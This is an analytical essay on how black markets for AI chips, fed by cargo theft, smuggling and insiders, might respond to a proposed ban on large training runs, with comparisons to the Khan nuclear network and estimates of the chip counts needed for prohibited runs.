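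In Rogelberg's *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (2026), David Warrick of the freight-security firm Overhaul says that international syndicates had recruited drivers and warehouse operators throughout the supply chain. Overhaul sells protection against cargo theft, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously. But Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (2026), drawing on an NBC report, says that thieves had overseas buyers lined up before they stole the goods.

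The New York Post reported that the value of stolen cargo in California rose 29 percent in 2026, from $277 million to $356 million, mainly because of thefts of Nvidia hardware. 24 Chasa attributes the totals to the Californian authorities. The Post interviewed Keith Lewis of CargoNet, a theft-reporting network owned by the data company Verisk, but CargoNet's own figures only partly support the newspaper's account.

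*Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that CargoNet counted 182 thefts in California in the third quarter, down from 261 a year earlier. Across the United States and Canada, incidents in the first nine months fell by a quarter to 2,072, while estimated losses rose by 39 percent to $718.9 million. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that the average value of a stolen load rose by 72 percent. Thieves were evidently choosing more valuable loads.

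It is less clear how much of this was AI hardware. Computers and accessories made up only 20 of the 547 incidents in the third quarter, down from 24 a year earlier. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) says organized groups were targeting both metals and high-end computer equipment, and that a few very large thefts had pushed up the average. Nvidia servers could explain much of the increase, but incident counts cannot establish that. The loss estimates also change as more reports come in. Verisk's *Cargo theft holds steady in Q3* (2025) put losses for the third quarter of 2025 at $111.9 million, but a year later Verisk put them at $205.1 million.

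Theft supplies only a small part of the black market. NBC reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June. Even if all of it had been B300 servers at the American price, thieves would have taken about 180 servers, equivalent to about 3,600 H100s. That is less than 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. The real share must be smaller, because the stolen goods included cables and memory.

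A small share could still matter under a training ban. The largest theft in these reports, in Reno, Nevada, involved $38 million of equipment. That much in B300 servers would provide around 1,400 H100 equivalents, enough to reach MIRI's training limit in just over eight days.

A ban could also make theft more attractive compared with fraud. Smugglers can now buy servers by lying about where they are going. Under MIRI's draft, they would also have to get approval for the transfer and deceive inspectors at the declared destination. A thief would need only a driver or warehouse worker willing to help. Strict supply rules could therefore shift the trade from fraudsters to people who already hijack trucks. If inspectors were tracking each shipment, they would at least learn of missing servers quickly, whereas in the Oakland case two weeks passed before anyone told the police.

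### Fewer and larger customers

According to 财经杂志, owners of B300 servers in China already struggle to tell serious buyers from competitors and curious onlookers, and they fear being reported. They use brokers to distance themselves from that risk. Under a use ban, each broker would be a possible witness.

Undercover police would give sellers a strong reason to prefer large orders. Suppose one in twenty potential customers is an informant or a police officer, and a seller wants to sell 500 servers. If he fills a hundred orders of five servers, his chance of avoiding both informants and police is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. That chance rises to 60 percent with ten orders of 50, and to 95 percent with a single order of 500. He can also spend months checking one customer, which he could not do for a hundred. Police would respond by posing as large buyers, so the risk on a big order might be well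 above one in twenty.

A shrinking market can also be more dangerous for each seller who stays. Suppose the police have enough staff to catch 20 smugglers a year. With 200 smugglers, each has a 10 percent chance of being caught. If only 40 remain and they are as easy to find as before, the chance rises to 50 percent. A smuggler who wants $1 million for each year of a ten-year sentence would then need $5 million a year to accept that risk. That adds $2.5 million to the price of each server if he sells two a year, or $100,000 if he sells 50.

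Small sellers would therefore tend to leave first. Those who stayed would have large customers, bribe officials or fear prison less than other people do. The police would probably catch fewer than half of them each year. The market could shrink a great deal while the average seller became more capable.

The black market could also collapse, because buyers and sellers who are afraid to advertise may never find each other. Even if they do, they have little reason to trust each other. A drug dealer has a reason not to cheat customers he wants back next week, but someone who sells 500 servers for $1.5 billion may not see the buyer again for four years, and could take the deposit and live off it. Organized crime could guarantee such a deal, much as the Mafia settled disputes among bookmakers, but the buyer would then have to trust the criminals to keep the purchase secret.

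A state can deter sellers from cheating it more easily than a private buyer can. A seller who cheated an intelligence service would have to fear retaliation, while a laboratory that had itself broken the law could do little. If trust becomes the main obstacle to buying chips, states are the buyers most likely to overcome it.

The size of a large order limits what ordinary criminals could supply. Five hundred servers cost $275 million at American prices, so thieves would need about seven hauls as large as the one in Reno. The Supermicro case suggests that industry insiders can move such quantities. A large buyer would also need networking equipment, spare parts and installation advice, which an insider could provide more easily than truck thieves could.

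States can also send their own agents instead of relying on profit-seeking smugglers. In December 2022, American prosecutors charged members of the Serniya network, which allegedly used front companies to buy semiconductors and testing equipment for Russia's military and intelligence services. One of the accused, a suspected Russian intelligence officer arrested in Estonia, returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. An agent who expects his government to rescue him needs less extra pay for the risk than an ordinary smuggler does.

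Chinese institutions have not needed such methods to buy restricted chips at home. C4ADS found purchases by universities and research institutes in government records, and most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. If Beijing joined a training ban and secretly broke it, its buyers would have to be more careful. According to The Insider, the Shenzhen seller had been supplying Russian and Iranian customers for four or five years, so smaller governments may already have contacts in the trade.

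### The Khan network

Nuclear smugglers have sold to a handful of state customers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and built a network of European suppliers for its nuclear weapons program. From 1987, he and his associates also sold the technology to other countries.

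*Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and David Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010) reconstruct the illicit nuclear trade. Many details come from suspects and governments with reasons to mislead, and estimates of the payments vary.

| Country | Dates | What the network sold or offered | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 and mid-1990s | Designs and samples, then parts for about 500 centrifuges | About $3 million each time |
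| Iraq | 1990 | A bomb design and help with purchases | $5 million asked, no sale |
| North Korea | 1990s to early 2000s | About two dozen centrifuges and technical help | Unclear, possibly missile technology |
| Libya | 1997–2003 | Centrifuges, an order for 10,000 more, and a bomb design | About $100 million or more |

Iraq's intelligence service suspected that the offer was a sting and asked for a sample. The Gulf War ended the contact before Iraq found any further evidence that the offer was genuine. With so few participants in the market, a genuine seller could not easily prove his good faith.

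Khan's main partners were engineers and businessmen, some of whom he had known since the 1970s. They ran much of the trade through Dubai, where export controls were weak. According to a Malaysian police report from 2004, one Iranian payment arrived as cash in two briefcases, and a Malaysian engineering company made centrifuge parts for the network under a contract worth about $3.4 million. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

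The export business lasted about 16 years, partly because Khan ran a state laboratory in a country that treated him as a national hero. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. Illegal sellers usually avoid advertising, but state protection made his laboratory confident enough to hand out brochures at an arms fair in Karachi in 2000.

Informants and a customer, Libya, brought down the Khan network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who helped supervise the work in Malaysia, was passing information to the CIA. In October 2003, American and British officials had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where inspectors found five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons program, and it handed over equipment and documents that exposed its suppliers. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president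 pardoned him the next day. The inspectors had missed another container of parts, which reached Libya in March 2004.

Most governments had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and only three are known to have bought from Khan. Libya, the largest customer, never got a working enrichment plant. But Iran based its first centrifuges on his designs, so even a sale worth a few million dollars could have serious consequences. Few of the sellers served long prison sentences, so the threat of heavy penalties did little to discourage them.

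### How chips differ from centrifuges

A chip smuggler would have an easier job than Khan in some ways. Khan's associates had to get parts made to unusual specifications, and an engineer who knew about centrifuges might recognize them. Chips come finished from the factory, in millions of identical copies, and have many legal uses. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need about 4,000 B300-generation chips, or 56 of the 72-chip racks described earlier. At 1.5 tonnes each, the racks would weigh about 84 tonnes and might fit into roughly as many containers as the BBC China was carrying for Libya.

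But chip buyers would have to keep buying. Iran learned to make centrifuges from the designs and parts it bought, and then no longer needed Khan to supply them. A government that buys 4,000 chips cannot copy them, because it lacks the factories. It will need replacements as the chips fail, and newer models if it wants to keep up. Repeat orders would give the seller a reason to deal honestly, but they would also give investigators more chances to find him.

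Investigators would also know where to start, because advanced chips come from a few companies that keep records of their customers. Khan, by contrast, could have parts made in any country with a good machine shop. According to Kozlowskyj, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would require a way of checking where exported chips are. Anyone who stole a truckload of these chips would have to disable the tracking or keep the chips shielded from it.

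On the other hand, a training ban that allowed inference would leave millions of chips in legal use, and the people who maintained them could become suppliers. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a data center with 100,000 H100s discards about 20,000 a year. A technician who falsely recorded another 1,000 as broken would add only 5 percent to that number and have enough chips for a prohibited run. To stop him, inspectors would have to test the chips he wrote off or watch him destroy them.

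## How far demand would have to fall

How far demand would have to fall depends on whether the ban's supporters want to reduce smuggling overall or prevent dangerous training runs. A thousand chips that a technician falsely recorded as broken would barely change an estimate of the black market, but they would be enough for a run that MIRI's draft prohibits. A ban could therefore end almost all smuggling and still fail to prevent a dangerous run.

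### Three measures of success

Researchers could measure the black market by the number of chips smuggled each year, which Epoch AI and others have tried to count. They could also measure it by sellers' earnings, which pay for bribes and attract organized crime, or by the size of the largest hidden cluster, which limits how large a training run anyone can complete in secret.

The cases that Epoch AI collected give a rough starting point for the first two measures. Smugglers reportedly sold about 44,000 H100e in China for $1 billion between April and July 2025. At that price, the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks they brought in that year would have sold for about $11 billion.

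Suppose a ban drives out every buyer except one, who orders 500 B300 servers at $6 million each. Smugglers now deliver the equivalent of 10,000 H100s and earn $3 billion. The number of chips has fallen by 98 percent and revenue by almost three quarters, but that buyer could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months.

Now suppose 5,000 laboratories buy one server each at the same price. Smugglers would earn $30 billion, nearly three times as much as before the ban. Yet each laboratory would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own server.

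The largest cluster matters most for a ban meant to stop dangerous training runs, because a single completed run can be very hard to undo. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Barnett thinks a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

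### From training runs to chips

To convert the size of a run into a number of chips, assume that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second, that it achieves 40 percent of this on average, and that the run has to finish in 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds). Each chip then contributes

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

and the number of chips is the size of the run divided by this figure. The assumptions are more cautious than the ones behind MIRI's own timings, which have an H100 doing 10^15 useful operations per second. At that speed, each run would take only two fifths as many chips.

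The last column of the table shows how far the smuggled total would have to fall from 660,000 H100e to be too small for the run, even if one buyer had all of it.

| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100s needed for 90 days | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's limit | 320 | 99.95% |
| 10^25 | Limit in another proposal | 3,200 | 99.5% |
| 2 × 10^25 | Common estimate for GPT-4 | 6,400 | 99.0% |
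| 5 × 10^26 | A large recent run | 160,000 | 76% |
| 10^27 | Limit in two other proposals | 320,000 | 51% |

If demand for smuggled chips had been 99 percent lower, smugglers would have delivered 6,600 H100e by the end of 2025. A single buyer with all of them could still complete one training run of GPT-4's size in three months. The run would take 200 days with 2,900 H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's interval after the same 99 percent cut, and 36 days with 16,000, the high end.

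The 660,000 chips accumulated over time, while a ban would mainly affect future purchases. If purchases fell by 99 percent from their 2025 rate, smugglers would deliver 4,800 H100e a year. A buyer who got every one of them would need about 16 months to collect enough for a GPT-4-sized run in 90 days, which would give the police that much longer to find him. The government would also have to register the chips already in the country, and if it missed 1 percent of them, the buyer could start sooner.

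Higher prices alone could not plausibly cut demand by 99 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the full price would have to rise 10,000-fold, from $3 million to $30 billion per server. Even at 1.11, the estimate for AI services, it would have to rise about 63-fold. These figures assume constant elasticity, which can't hold over such a range because buyers would run out of money long before a server cost $30 billion. But the calculation still shows that most of the fall would have to come from buyers leaving the market or smugglers having nothing to sell.

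### What the remaining chips could do

A training run that used more than 10^24 FLOP would not in itself be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues set the limit that low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. Companies have already gone far beyond it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

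Other proposals are less strict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would allow runs up to 10^27 but require licenses from 10^25. A higher limit makes a ban easier to enforce, and at 10^27 halving the black market would almost be enough, but it does not make the runs below the limit any safer.

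The remaining 6,600 H100e would also have to work together. If 66 owners had 100 each, each would need almost 16 years for a training run of GPT-4's size. It is harder to say what one owner could do with chips in several buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that cut communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more, so distance matters less than it did.

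Barnett suggests that if such methods improve, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips that people may keep unregistered, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower chip limit would mean inspecting many more people, and a skilled developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

A ban could make clusters smaller or larger. Private buyers would keep them small for fear of informants, but sellers would prefer a few large orders for the same reason. A buyer protected by a state would not have this fear, so only the sellers' preference for large orders would remain.

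A hidden team might also use its chips inefficiently. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models by their training computation and their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to get the same score. A team without the best methods could therefore need far more than 6,400 chips to match what a good company achieves with 6,400.

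Mertens and colleagues also found that computation accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. So even a very skilled team with a few thousand chips would struggle to overtake the leading companies' existing models unless algorithms improved a great deal.

### How fast the number of chips falls

Algorithms have been improving quickly, but researchers' estimates of the rate vary widely. They usually measure progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later.

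Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single score for each model. They assumed that a model's score, C, depends on its training computation, F, as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Their average for k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on which models they used to find k. The Llama 2 family gave a factor of four and Llama 3.1 gave a factor of 20.

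MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it takes the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far and draws a line through them. The median line implied a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgment gave 60. After considering other research, he settled on 20. A commenter on the paper thought factors of 16 to 26 were reasonable for test scores but overstated progress in catching up with older models.

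Anson Ho gives his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), but says it might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper led by Ho (2024) | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI (2025) | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10 | 2–50 |

The range for the 2024 paper shows how fragile these numbers are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the paper originally found the requirement halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about two to six a year, the same range as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A later calculation with updated data produced the much wider range in the table.

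The next table shows, for different rates, how long it would be before someone could train a model as capable as one that takes 160,000 H100s today. It assumes 90 days of training on either the 6,600 chips left after a 99 percent fall or the 16 that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep.

| Yearly reduction factor | Years until 6,600 chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 13 |
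| 3 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Ho's best guess is that a halt meant to last decades would fail within a few years without research restrictions like those in MIRI's draft. Barnett considers further algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make people forget a better method.

A ban might slow algorithmic progress even if it didn't restrict research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from using a few good methods at ever larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the computation of an older design in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, and a twenty-sixth in runs of 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continued, its advantage would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. This is a very long extrapolation because, as Epoch AI points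 out, the experiments stopped at 10^18. If it is right, a law that stopped runs from growing would also stop part of the improvement in efficiency.

Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. In one early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of its training computation. Distillation would help a hidden team match existing models but would help much less in surpassing them. The number of chips needed to match an existing model may therefore fall faster than the number needed to build a better one.

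Better algorithms would weaken some parts of a ban sooner than others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, because the buildings that house small clusters look ordinary. Inspectors could still track each new chip from the factory and monitor the chips in registered data centers, no matter how few chips a prohibited run needed.

### Four cases

How a ban performs on the three measures depends largely on two things: whether the host state enforces it, and how many chips leak out of the legal supply. The table uses the following assumptions:

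- With loose supply, smugglers can get as many chips as they did in 2025.
- With tight supply, one new chip in 2,000 escapes the monitoring system. If the world makes the equivalent of 12.5 million H100s a year, about 6,000 H100e reach the black market.
- Where the host state enforces the ban, nineteen in twenty buyers leave the market and the rest buy half as much.

| Host state and supply | Chips smuggled per year (H100e) | Sellers' yearly revenue | Largest hidden cluster (H100e) |
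|---|---|---|---|
| Complicit, loose | 480,000 (evidence) | $11 billion (evidence, but rough) | 100,000 or more (assumption) |
| Complicit, tight | 6,000 (assumption) | Unknown, perhaps still billions (assumption) | 6,000 after a year, plus any stockpile (assumption) |
| Enforcing, loose | 12,000 (assumption) | $0.3 billion (assumption) | About 10,000 (some evidence) |
| Enforcing, tight | Up to 6,000 (assumption) | $0.1 billion or more (assumption) | Up to 6,000 after a year (assumption) |

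Only the first row starts from observations. It treats China in 2025 as a complicit host, since buyers there had nothing to fear from their own police. The size of the largest cluster is still a guess, because a list of sales does not show who ended up with the chips. The largest single orders Epoch AI lists are for 2,000 to 2,400 chips, but it estimates that the hardware that allegedly went to a single company in the Supermicro case amounts to about 141,000 H100e. One owner with all of that hardware could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 103 days.

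If the host is complicit but supply is tight, almost all of the reduction comes from the supply rules rather than the ban on use. Koopmanschap and Barten think such rules are feasible because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Barnett also expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Nobody has run such a system, though, so a leak rate of one chip in 2,000 is only a target.

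A stockpile could matter much more than that leak. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e were about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the total was roughly 22 million. The AI Futures Project's forecasters thought 1.5 percent of existing chips might stay hidden, which would be about 330,000 H100e. If one state controlled all of them, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days without smuggling any chips. Barnett warns that governments may also have many chips in military data centers and refuse inspections.

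Where the host enforces the ban but supply is loose, smuggling and revenue both fall by about 97 percent. That still leaves 12,000 H100e, almost enough for two simultaneous runs of GPT-4's size. The table limits the largest cluster to about 10,000 H100e because satellites can reliably find larger sites, according to the one study that tested this. Informants might expose a cluster of that size sooner, while an owner who hid it well might exceed the limit.

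Under both enforcement and tight supply, even a buyer who got every chip smuggled in a year would have slightly too few to finish a GPT-4-sized training run in 90 days. The buyer could wait for more chips or let the run take longer, but either would give the police more time. Sellers might still earn as much as they did in 2025 by selling about 1 percent as many chips, if the last few buyers wanted them badly enough to pay 80 times the 2025 price.
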